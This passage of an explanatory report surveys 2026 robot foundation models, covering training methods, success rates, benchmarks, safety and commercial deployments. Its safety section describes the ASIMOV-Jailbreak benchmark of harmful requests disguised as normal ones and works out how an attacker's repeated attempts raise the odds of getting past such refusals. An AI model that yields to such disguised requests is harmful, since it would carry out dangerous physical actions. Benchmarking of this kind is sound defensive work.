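Here r is the reward at each step, V is the value and N is the number of steps over which the team judges the movement. Suppose the value is −1,000 and the robot spends 50 steps smoothing a sleeve. If the value rises to −900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps further ahead than expected. If the sleeve slips instead and the value falls to −1,050, the advantage is −100.

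Software then labels each movement with the words "Advantage: positive" if its score is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Operators' corrections always get the positive label. The team then retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with these labels in its input. The training is still ordinary imitation, but the policy learns which movements go with which label. When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". The team can collect new attempts with the improved policy and repeat the process.

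Because the labels apply to individual moments, the policy can learn a good grasp from a failed attempt and learn to avoid the fumbling in a successful one. The robot can therefore become faster than the people who taught it.

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, or successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. The robots made 300 attempts with T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, without corrections, and throughput rose by half. For box assembly, each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

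At the limit of ten minutes per box, 960 practice attempts could take 160 hours of robot time, and people still have to judge the results and reset the scene. A packaging plant that folds the same box all year could easily justify that, but hardly anyone would do it to teach a robot one household chore.

### Making use of failures

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each job. Physical Intelligence then used the specialists' attempts, along with other robots' failures and clumsy demonstrations, to train a single general model, π0.7. The model can learn from data of such mixed quality because its prompt includes labels for speed, quality and mistakes. If a robot grasps a shirt well and then drops it, an annotator can mark only the drop as a mistake, and the model can still learn from the grasp.

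To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the demonstrations and on the whole set, with and without labels. Adding the worse demonstrations could make the robot worse without labels, but with them it kept improving even though the average quality of the data fell.

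π0.7 roughly matched the RECAP specialists on their own jobs, and got through more boxes and varied laundry per hour than they did. When the team left the robots' own attempts out of its training data, it did worse on all of these jobs. A company with many robots at work may therefore collect valuable training data as a by-product, although somebody still has to label it.

### What one new task or robot costs

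Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada. The robots in its demonstrations include the SO101, a small arm with an open-source design. If recording each example takes a minute and resetting takes another, 200 examples take just under seven hours.

Hard tasks can need far more data. Xiaomi's earlier model used 338 hours of teleoperation for taking apart Lego and 400 hours for folding towels (*Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, 2026). Its successor averaged 75 per cent success on four difficult tasks with under ten hours of data for each, compared with 40 per cent for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5. That is rapid progress, but robots trained on few examples may still fail often. When Wu and colleagues gave LingBot-VLA 130 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks, it succeeded in only about 17 per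 cent of its attempts, and the rival models they tested did worse.

Sometimes a robot needs no new examples. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms used to record its folding data. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced teleoperators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The model changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the lighter arms had tilted the gripper. Developers could therefore record a skill on light, cheap arms and use it on industrial ones.

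A person can also teach π0.7 a longer task by talking it through the steps, as with the sweet potato and the air fryer. The developers then train the high-level policy on the coach's instructions, paired with the camera images. Across five tasks, the robot afterwards did about as well alone as it had with its coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it. Coaching depends on the model already being able to perform each step. Ai and colleagues put success at 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent for familiar ones.

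### What a small firm or a household can use

For a workshop that can't afford an integrator, showing a robot what to do could replace much of the programming. Someone still has to choose the gripper, place the cameras and do the rest of the integration. Software has also been an obstacle. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) observed that robot builders lacked the ready-made models that app developers take for granted.

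Open models fill part of this gap. Physical Intelligence has released π0's weights with code for fine-tuning it on small to medium amounts of a user's own data, and Robbyant has released LingBot-VLA. Some open models can be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card. Connecting them to a robot is also getting easier. *XPolicyLab* (2026) presents a common interface for 42 robot policies. In a test with one typical policy, the interface cut the connection work from over five hours to two, and AI coding agents cut it further to thirty minutes. A firm that uses an open model still needs someone comfortable with the software, but it can keep its data and model to itself.

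The alternative is to rent access to a model. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of an online service, the Pi API. A customer uploads demonstrations, and the company's computers use them to fine-tune its latest model, which then sends movement commands to the customer's robot over the internet. The customer watches where the robot fails, records more examples of those cases and trains again. After four days of this, Almond, a start-up that makes a two-armed robot, had a robot that could smooth the rough edges off spacers for its own assembly.

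The service has a waiting list. Its early users were mostly robotics companies, which already had robots and engineers, and some had trouble with their network connections. The service's long-term price is hard to guess because Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet in late October, when it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Google DeepMind's On-Device 2, which would avoid the network problem, is open only to early-access partners.

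Teaching a household robot a task saves more time the more often the task comes up. If emptying the dishwasher takes ten minutes a day, a household that spends seven hours on demonstrations gets that time back in about six weeks, provided the robot does the job properly. For a half-hour job that comes up twice a year, it would take seven years. Rare jobs are therefore worth giving to a household robot only if it can do them from spoken instructions, or if somebody else has already taught the model.

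## How reliably do these models carry out physical tasks?

A robot that can empty the dishwasher saves a household time only if it usually finishes without help and without breaking the plates. Success rates published in 2026 for real robots range from zero, for sorting coloured blocks with a cheap arm, to 96 per cent, for picking out metal brackets in Mercedes-Benz factories. The robots, tasks and scoring rules differ so much that a percentage means little without the details of the test.

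### Shirts and sweet potatoes

The shirt-folding test in which π0.7 roughly matched expert teleoperators (80 per cent against 80.6) is unusual because it tested people as well as the model. Ai and colleagues gave each of the ten operators three attempts with no practice. The shirt always started flat on the table, and the model and the operators had the same time limit. Each of three folds earned one point if it lined up to within five inches, and the quality of the finished fold was worth three. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points.

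Thirty human attempts are too few for a close comparison. If the operators had succeeded in 24 of them, their long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 per cent. (No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6 per cent, though 25 out of 31 does.) The human success rate is also a fairly low standard, because the operators were steering industrial arms by remote control, on a task they had never tried with those arms. They would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt with their own hands.

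For many other tasks, Ai and colleagues report a progress score instead of a success rate. Changing a bin bag is worth 12 points, including one for getting the new bag into the bin and over its rim. A robot that completes every other step scores 92 per cent, even though a person still has to fit the bag.

π0.7 didn't finish the air-fryer task until a person had coached it. The task is worth four points, for opening the appliance, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the appliance. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, cites TechCrunch as reporting that success rose from about 5 to 95 per cent after half an hour spent improving how people explained the task. If this second-hand figure is right, an owner might have to experiment with the wording of each new chore.

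People disagree about how new this task was. Ai and colleagues searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, an open dataset. They considered all of these quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in a DROID video, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data, they can't be sure which tasks are new.

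Neither owners nor developers can reliably predict which chores a robot will complete. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* that it is hard to know "where it will succeed or fail". A robot with an average success rate of 70 per cent on unfamiliar tasks might complete one chore nearly every time and another almost never.

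### Hands, grippers and a toolbox lid

Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July, does some physical tasks more reliably than others. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the results from the company's charts.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
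| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms with grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

To change a light bulb, a robot has to unscrew the old one and screw in a new one. Unscrewing is probably easier because the old bulb is already in the thread, while the robot has to line up the new one. If the success rates for unscrewing (92%) and screwing in (36%) are independent, the robot would complete both steps about a third of the time (0.92 × 0.36 = 0.33).

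Parada presents tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag as examples of the model's new dexterity. The robot can do both, but it fails more often than it succeeds. A demonstration video normally shows one successful attempt, so viewers can't tell how often the robot fails.

Google tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, released in November, on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 100 per cent gain could mean going from 40 to 80 per cent. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the underlying success rates. Closing the lid of a black toolbox went from 0 to 93 per cent, taking a mug off its hook and putting it on the table from 29 to 75, and brushing rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52.

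That is fast progress for less than four months, if the earlier baseline was Gemini Robotics 2. But a robot that leaves rubbish on the floor nearly half the time isn't much use as a cleaner.

### The same kind of model on a cheap arm

Most published tests use expensive robots. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) used a small open-source arm that hobbyists build to compare three VLAs (π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X) with ACT, an older imitation method that has no vision-language pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on 100 demonstrations of each task, then gave it 20 attempts per task, for a total of 320 attempts across the four models.

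| Model | Move a pen across the table | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% |

Each model attempted each task 20 times, so one success adds five percentage points to its score on that task. SmolVLA's average is lower than ACT's because of a single attempt, and the gap between Wall-X and π0.5 on the pen holder could easily be luck. The differences between tasks are too large to be luck. The best models almost always moved one pen, but no model sorted the blocks more than twice.

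Yu and Qiu looked for four kinds of failure: the arm losing its grip, repeating a movement without getting anywhere, carrying on as if a failed step had worked, and missing a precise position. They meant to give each failed attempt one main cause, but their counts overlap, so the percentages measure how often each problem occurred. Grip problems and repeated movements each appeared in more than 90 per cent of every model's failures. The share of failures in which the arm carried on after an unnoticed mistake ranged from 46 per cent for π0.5 to 98 per cent for ACT.

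In the sorting task, all 18 of π0.5's failures involved grip problems, but only five involved losing track of the situation. This suggests that it usually identified the right block but couldn't hold on to it. The arm is partly responsible, since its motors are imprecise and its joints have some slack. Yu and Qiu tested only one type of arm, so they couldn't separate its faults from the models', though a household that buys a cheap robot would have to deal with both.

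The packing task also shows how much recovering from errors matters. Across all tasks, π0.5 recovered from about 31 per cent of its errors, compared with 3 per cent for SmolVLA. π0.5 packed the box successfully 11 times, six of them after a recovery, according to Yu and Qiu. Without those six, its success rate would have been 25 per cent instead of 55.

### Why near-perfect simulation scores can collapse

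Researchers prefer to test in simulation, where they can run many attempts without breaking anything. The benchmark they report most often for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a Franka robot arm. Many models now score 97 or 98 per cent on it, some without earlier training on robot data.

Kadam and Parsa describe two tests in which other researchers changed the scenes slightly. In LIBERO-PRO, moving objects a short way from their training positions cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90 per cent to zero. π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time in one group of tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, a new camera angle or a new starting pose for the arm cut success from about 95 per cent to less than 30 per cent.

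Such a collapse can happen because the standard test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Suppose a bowl is always within 2 cm of the same spot, and the gripper opens wide enough to tolerate an error of 3 cm. A model can then score 100 per cent by always reaching for that spot, without using the camera images to find the bowl. Training won't correct this, because the memorised movement closely matches the demonstrations. If someone moves the bowl 6 cm, the gripper misses it every time.

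Instructions can become redundant in the same way if a particular layout of objects always goes with the same task, because a model can then choose its movements from the layout alone. LIBERO-Plus found that many models largely ignored the instructions.

Some newer simulations make memorising harder. RoboTwin 2.0 varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of instructions. SimplerEnv copies the appearance and control behaviour of particular real robots, and its developers found that its results correlate strongly with those from tests on real robots.

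Testing on real robots takes longer, because somebody has to judge each attempt and put the objects back. AutoEval automates both jobs, so a robot can run tests day and night, and AutoEval's scores closely match those from tests that people run. RoboArena shares the work among seven institutions that have the same type of robot. An evaluator compares two models without knowing which is which. More than 600 of these comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than testing at one central site. But a buyer can't learn from a ranking how often the best model fails, because a model could win nine comparisons out of ten and still fail half its attempts.

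### What 96 per cent means on a production line

In the Mercedes-Benz trial, the Apollo 2 humanoid sorted brackets into containers on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with a reported success rate of 96 per cent. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). That small drop may be the most encouraging part of the trial, because some models perform badly when a bowl is in a new place.

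Google didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网. The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be known. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent, whereas 960 successes out of 1,000 would almost certainly put it between 94 and 98 per cent. The robot reportedly worked autonomously, but it is unclear who dealt with dropped brackets and how often they had to.

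It is also unclear whether the 96 per cent refers to brackets or to whole containers. If it is the rate per bracket and the robot handles 60 an hour, the robot makes 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 mistakes an hour, or one every 25 minutes on average. At that rate, the chance of getting all the brackets right in a container of ten is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 per cent. If 96 per cent is instead the rate for whole containers of ten, the robot handles about 99.6 per cent of brackets correctly and makes a mistake only about once every four hours. Someone would therefore have to step in about ten times as often in the first case as in the second.

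| Success per item | Ten items in a row | Mistakes in eight hours, at 60 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 48 |
| 96% | 66% | 19 |
| 99% | 90% | 5 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.5 |

An internet commenter quoted by 智东西 made the same point, that the remaining 4 per cent matters most on an assembly line. Raising the success rate from 90 to 96 per cent removes more than half of the mistakes, but a robot that works a whole shift alone needs a rate closer to 99.9 per cent.

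It doesn't have to get there by succeeding on every first try. If a robot succeeds with probability p and recovers from a fraction R of its failures, each item ends up right with probability

p + (1 − p)R

A robot that succeeds on the first try with 96 per cent of items has a 66 per cent chance of completing ten in a row if it can't recover from failures. If it recovers from 31 per cent of them, as π0.5 did on the SO-101, the chance rises to 76 per cent. If it could recover from 90 per cent, the chance would be 96 per cent.

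These sums are accurate only if failures are independent, and often they aren't. If most of the mistakes involve a few oily brackets, the robot will complete more containers than the table shows, because the other containers have no difficult parts. But retrying will help less, since an oily bracket will probably slip again.

The robot has to detect a mistake before it can recover from it. Google DeepMind's planner, ER 2, can check whether a step succeeded and suggest a correction. Hansen and Xu report that it identifies key moments in a video with 91.3 per cent accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how well it detects misplaced brackets, but a checker that judged brackets with the same accuracy, at 60 brackets an hour, would catch 2.2 of the 2.4 real mistakes. It would also wrongly flag 8.7 per cent of the 57.6 correct brackets, or about five an hour, so the robot would spend more time rechecking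 correct brackets than fixing misplaced ones.

### Speed

A reliable robot can still be too slow to be useful. Its successes per hour equal 3,600p/t, where p is the success rate and t is the time per attempt in seconds. Gemini Robotics 2.5 completes tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster than the earlier baseline. If taking down the mug used to take 60 seconds and the robot is now 25 per cent faster, an attempt takes 48 seconds. The success rate also rose from 29 to 75 per cent, so the robot would go from about 17 successes an hour to 56, with most of the gain coming from the higher success rate.

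Google DeepMind compares the new model's speed with an older model's, and Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with their own specialist robots, but neither comparison includes how long a person would take. Some of Ai and colleagues' kitchen tasks take the robot up to five minutes, while a person could probably put a sweet potato in an air fryer in fifteen seconds.

How much a robot's speed matters depends on the setting. A family that is out all day may not mind if the robot takes three hours to fold the laundry. But if a production line needs a full container every three minutes and the robot takes four, the robot will fall behind even if it never makes a mistake.

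### Safety near people

Making a robot faster makes it more dangerous, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed. If the moving parts weigh 5 kg, they carry about 0.16 joules at 25 cm a second and 2.5 joules at one metre a second, sixteen times as much. Delay adds to the risk. π0.7 sometimes acts on an image more than 0.6 seconds old, and in that time a robot hand moving at one metre a second travels more than 60 cm.

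A VLA alone is therefore poor protection against a robot hitting someone. Cobots already limit their own force and speed, whatever program they run, and a robot with a VLA can have the same limits, though it will work more slowly. Google DeepMind adds a check by the planner. Parada writes that ER 2 is better than earlier models at detecting people nearby, and that it can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Stopping is harder for a humanoid than for an arm on a bench, because a standing humanoid that cuts the power to its motors may fall on the person nearby.

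The company's ASIMOV benchmarks test a different part of safety, the decisions a model makes about what to do. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, correctly predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5 per cent of them and ER 2 resisted 82 per cent. Argon is a different model from Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moved the arms in the Mercedes-Benz trial.

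Argon's result is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At ER 2's rate, ten attempts would give an 86 per cent chance.

Neither benchmark measures how hard an arm hits someone or how often a robot drops a knife. A robot could refuse every dangerous request and still knock a pan of boiling water off the stove while carrying out a harmless one. Short trials reveal little about such accidents because they are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, its developers would need about 30,000 hours of operation without an injury. Running around the clock, one robot would take more than three years to reach that total, and a hundred robots would take twelve and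 a half days.

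## What paid work do these robots do now, and what jobs surround them?

Most new humanoids go to research and education, performances and exhibitions, or government centres where people operate robots to record training data, rather than to employers who want physical work done. Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports that 69 per cent went to these three groups, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) gives IDC's total for 2025 as about 18,500, so the number going to customers outside these groups rose from about 3,000 in all of 2025 to nearly 8,000 in the first half of 2026.

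ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists other estimates of 19,100, over 22,000 and over 30,000 for the same six months. The highest comes from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

The estimates differ even more on what the robots are used for. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts 13 per cent of its 22,000 robots in manufacturing and 5 per cent in warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 in total. But TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that over 70 per cent of the 19,100 robots shipped went to "industrial and commercial applications". Part of this gap probably comes from how the robots are categorised. Event companies in China rent small humanoids to perform for audiences, which Counterpoint counts as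 entertainment but another firm could easily count as commercial use. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for a question about jobs.

Some robots that reach customers do very little. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog post, cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but only a few thousand were working.

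Simpler robots are far more common. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026). IDC counted about 155,000 commercial service robots shipped in 2025, mostly for delivery and cleaning. Even factory robots that use AI to adapt to their surroundings usually have conventional bodies. IDC valued China's market for such systems at 5.74 billion yuan in 2025, and industrial robots accounted for 3.62 billion yuan, or 63 per cent.

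### Lifting totes and loading metal

Companies have published output figures for only a few humanoid deployments.

| Robot | Place | Task | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | GXO warehouse, Georgia | Lifting totes onto conveyors | Over 100,000 totes in about 17 months |
| Digit | Schaeffler car-parts plants | Carrying bins of parts | About 25,000 totes |
| Figure 02 | BMW plant, South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | Over 90,000 parts in 11 months |
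| G2 | Seat-belt component line, China | Handling components | 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial |

Digit, made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest commercial records of any humanoid. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it moves plastic storage boxes called totes from wheeled robots to conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024.

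Agility's robots handled 100,000 totes at one site in roughly 510 days, an average of 196 a day, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). A practised warehouse worker handles dozens an hour, so together the robots did about as much in a day as one person does in a shift. Agility lists three robots at the site, according to Nexithon Technologies. If there were three throughout, each averaged about 65 totes a day, which would take little more than an hour at one tote a minute. The average includes any days when the robots weren't running, so they can probably work much faster than this.

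Agility also reports about 98 per cent accuracy "while on-task". If that means 98 of every 100 totes end up in the right place, somebody has to deal with about four mistakes a day at the average rate. The company says its robots have run for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. It doesn't publish the number of totes per robot-hour or how often a person has to help. A customer would need both figures to know how much labour the robot saves.

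Digit's record shows what a humanoid body can do in a warehouse, but it provides little evidence about VLAs. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes a mix of traditional control, skills learned from teleoperated demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. According to NVIDIA, Agility uses simulation to train the controller that keeps Digit steady. Separate fleet software coordinates the handover of each tote. Digit can do this job without understanding an instruction such as "put the blue box on the shelf."

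Figure AI's Figure 02 robots loaded metal parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant for 11 months and contributed to more than 30,000 X3s. That works out to three parts per car and fewer than 400 parts per weekday. Figure then retired the robots. Figure has developed a VLA called Helix, but it is unclear how much of the work at BMW relied on Helix. BMW is now testing a Hexagon Robotics humanoid at its Leipzig plant, and Sellers reports that BMW sees humanoids as an addition to its existing automation.

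The Chinese trial is the most impressive for speed and reliability. According to Nexithon Technologies, the G2 made no errors in 2,283 tasks and cut the time per component from 18 seconds to 12.9, which raises output per hour by about 40 per cent. A single day can't establish that the robot never fails, because one that averaged three mistakes a shift would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a shift without any. But the result suggests a much higher success rate than in most laboratory tests of VLAs, probably because the robot repeated one task in a controlled place. Nexithon also cites a report that robots in Chinese sewing factories separate pieces of fabric with 97 per cent success.

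VLAs are now moving from laboratories to workplaces. One example is the Mercedes-Benz trial with Apollo 2. Counterpoint also reports that the Chinese company Galbot has developed VLAs specifically for industrial work and tested its robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL. Galbot shipped over 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Its robots also work in unstaffed pharmacies through a partnership with the delivery company Meituan. The start-up Almond uses a VLA in production on a much smaller scale. Its two-armed robot smooths spacers using Physical Intelligence's online service.

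In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters special report from August, Tang Wenbin, who runs the robotics company Yuanli Lingji, says much of what people see is "dancing disguised as working". Half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters that the robots struggle when a task departs from the routine.

### What employers plan to buy

GXO is probably the best customer to watch, because it has tried several humanoids and still wants more. GXO will put Digit into two more American warehouses, with work due to start in early 2027 (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*). It has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years.

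That plan depends on Apollo meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety in trials that begin in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The trials will cover picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes. Apollo has already reached 96 per cent of the human benchmark in test tasks such as kitting (gathering the parts for a set), according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026).

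GXO employs about 150,000 people. If all 1,000 robots arrived, worked at 96 per cent of a person's speed and covered two shifts a day, they would do the work of about 1,900 people, or 1.3 per cent of the workforce. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has told investors that the company isn't yet making a return on its humanoids and doesn't expect to for a couple of years.

Tesla's plans are much larger. It began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. According to Sellers, Elon Musk told investors on 21 October that output wouldn't reach 20,000 robots a week for at least a year, and that other companies could probably start buying Optimus around the end of 2027. That rate is just over a million robots a year. In September, IDC forecast that all makers together would ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, so Musk's target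 and IDC's forecast can't both be close to right.

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), published in April, put 2030 shipments at over 510,000, so IDC raised its forecast by about half in five months. Shipments would have to roughly double every year to get from Counterpoint's projection of 50,000 this year to 750,000 in 2030. That is much slower than their recent growth, but recent growth started from a very small base and depended heavily on buyers who wanted robots for shows and research.

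Gartner, a technology advisory firm, is more cautious about workplaces. It predicts that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 will use them in production in manufacturing or supply chains. Gartner analyst Abdil Tunca, quoted by Sellers, calls the technology "immature". The firm expects wheeled robots built for a particular purpose to do better in busy warehouses for now.

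This could be true even if IDC is right about shipments, because the two forecasts measure different things. A handful of carmakers and logistics companies could buy tens of thousands of robots, while schools, shops and families buy the rest. IDC raised its forecast partly because Chinese companies have started selling small, cheap humanoids to consumers as companions and for teaching children, and these robots count as shipments even though they don't do factory work.

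Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects a multi-trillion-dollar industry. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) says Agility told investors it might deploy around 800 of its newest Digit robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030. It has built about ten of them so far. Both forecasts may be far off. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls estimates of robot demand "inherently speculative", especially for humanoids, in its *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*. IT Brief UK reports that Agility, Figure and Apptronik each shipped only tens of robots in 2025.

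Trade policy adds to the uncertainty in the United States. Chinese companies built about 95 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission blocked new authorisations for foreign-made robots on security grounds. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) concludes that humanoids are the robots most affected. American employers will therefore depend more on domestic makers that have hardly begun mass production.

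Even IDC's 2030 figure of 750,000 robots is small compared with the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. If each robot replaced one worker, about one worker in 4,800 would lose their job. Several years of sales at that rate could matter a good deal in warehousing but would barely change total employment.

### The people who train, watch and repair robots

Humanoids at training centres need people to teach them before they can replace any workers. At a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, Reuters journalists saw more than 100 humanoids and a dozen trainers, who used headsets and hand-held controllers to guide robots through tasks such as packaging noodles and making coffee. Skill is valuable in this work because a novice might need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, while an experienced trainer might need 50. If each attempt takes a minute, the novice needs five hours and the experienced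 trainer needs 50 minutes.

But the jobs don't look secure. The regional government paid for the robots and related equipment through an $18 million contract, and the centre hopes to sell its data to factories. Three staff members told Reuters that the centre had no clear way to become profitable, because it costs a lot to run and the data sells for little. American robot companies depend on outside money too. Agility had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, so investors were paying for nearly all of its engineers and support staff.

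Pay for similar work varies widely by country. In 2024, Tesla advertised jobs in California at up to $48 an hour for people to walk around in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets, recording movements for Optimus. In 2025, the news site Rest of World described operators in Manila who monitor shelf-stacking robots in Japanese convenience stores and take control when one has trouble. They earned about $250 to $315 a month and each looked after around 50 robots, so even the highest wage came to only about $6 per robot per month. These operators do part of a shelf stacker's job, but someone who lost that job in Tokyo couldn't live on a Manila operator's wage.

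Collecting data doesn't employ many people for long. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers would take 50 people a year, at 2,000 hours each. Even if the company had thrown away nine hours for every hour it kept, the work would have taken 500 people a year. The total is larger because dozens of companies are building robot models, but one person's recordings can train every robot that runs the model, whereas a warehouse worker moves boxes in only one warehouse.

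Video labelling is likely to disappear first, since Xiaomi already uses a VLM for it. Routine demonstrations will probably follow, because π0.7 can learn from other robots' attempts and from spoken coaching. Developers will still need people to record unusual tasks and failures.

Demand for remote operators rises with the number of robots and falls as each robot needs less help. If 1,000 robots each need help for six minutes in every hour, they keep 100 operators busy. If better models reduce that to 36 seconds and the fleet grows to 10,000, there is still work for 100 operators. The number of these jobs could therefore hold steady for years while human labour per robot falls by nine-tenths. Once the fleet stops growing, each further improvement reduces the number of operators needed.

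Maintenance jobs should last longer, because motors and grippers wear out however good the model is. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Amazon employed more than 160 robotics technicians at its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, or about one for every twelve other workers. The technicians started at $24.45 an hour, while most of the other 2,000 or so workers started at $19.50.

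According to the same report, Shreveport needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation. If about 2,160 people worked there, automation had removed the need for roughly 720 more, and the technicians' jobs offset less than a quarter of those. Other new jobs, designing and building the robots, would be elsewhere and usually require different training.

### Exposure, adoption and lost jobs

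People often mix up three quantities when they estimate robots' effect on work. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do. Adoption is how many employers use the machine, and job loss is how many positions disappear as a result.

Suppose 1,000 people load parts into machines, and robots could do 60 per cent of their work. If the employers of 5 per cent of these workers buy robots, the robots take over work equal to 30 full-time jobs. If those employers use half the time saved to increase output and half to reduce staff, they cut 15 jobs. An article could truthfully call the occupation 60 per cent exposed even though 98.5 per cent of its jobs remained.

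McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) estimates how exposed jobs are to automation by dividing occupations into tasks and comparing the abilities each task requires with what existing technology can do. It finds that robots could in theory take over about 13 per cent of the hours that Americans work, and software 44 per cent. The estimate does not consider whether a robot would be cheaper than a person or how long companies would take to install one.

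The deployments of 2026 suggest that the physical jobs most exposed are those of warehouse hands, machine loaders and packers, because robots are now moving totes, loading machines, sorting parts and packing. These tasks repeat many times a day in a place the employer controls, and a dropped box usually does little harm. A plumber or home carer, by contrast, faces a different room and problem on each visit, and a mistake can flood a kitchen or injure someone. Cleaning falls in between, because wheeled machines already clean large floors, but π0.7 and its rivals still struggle with many household chores.

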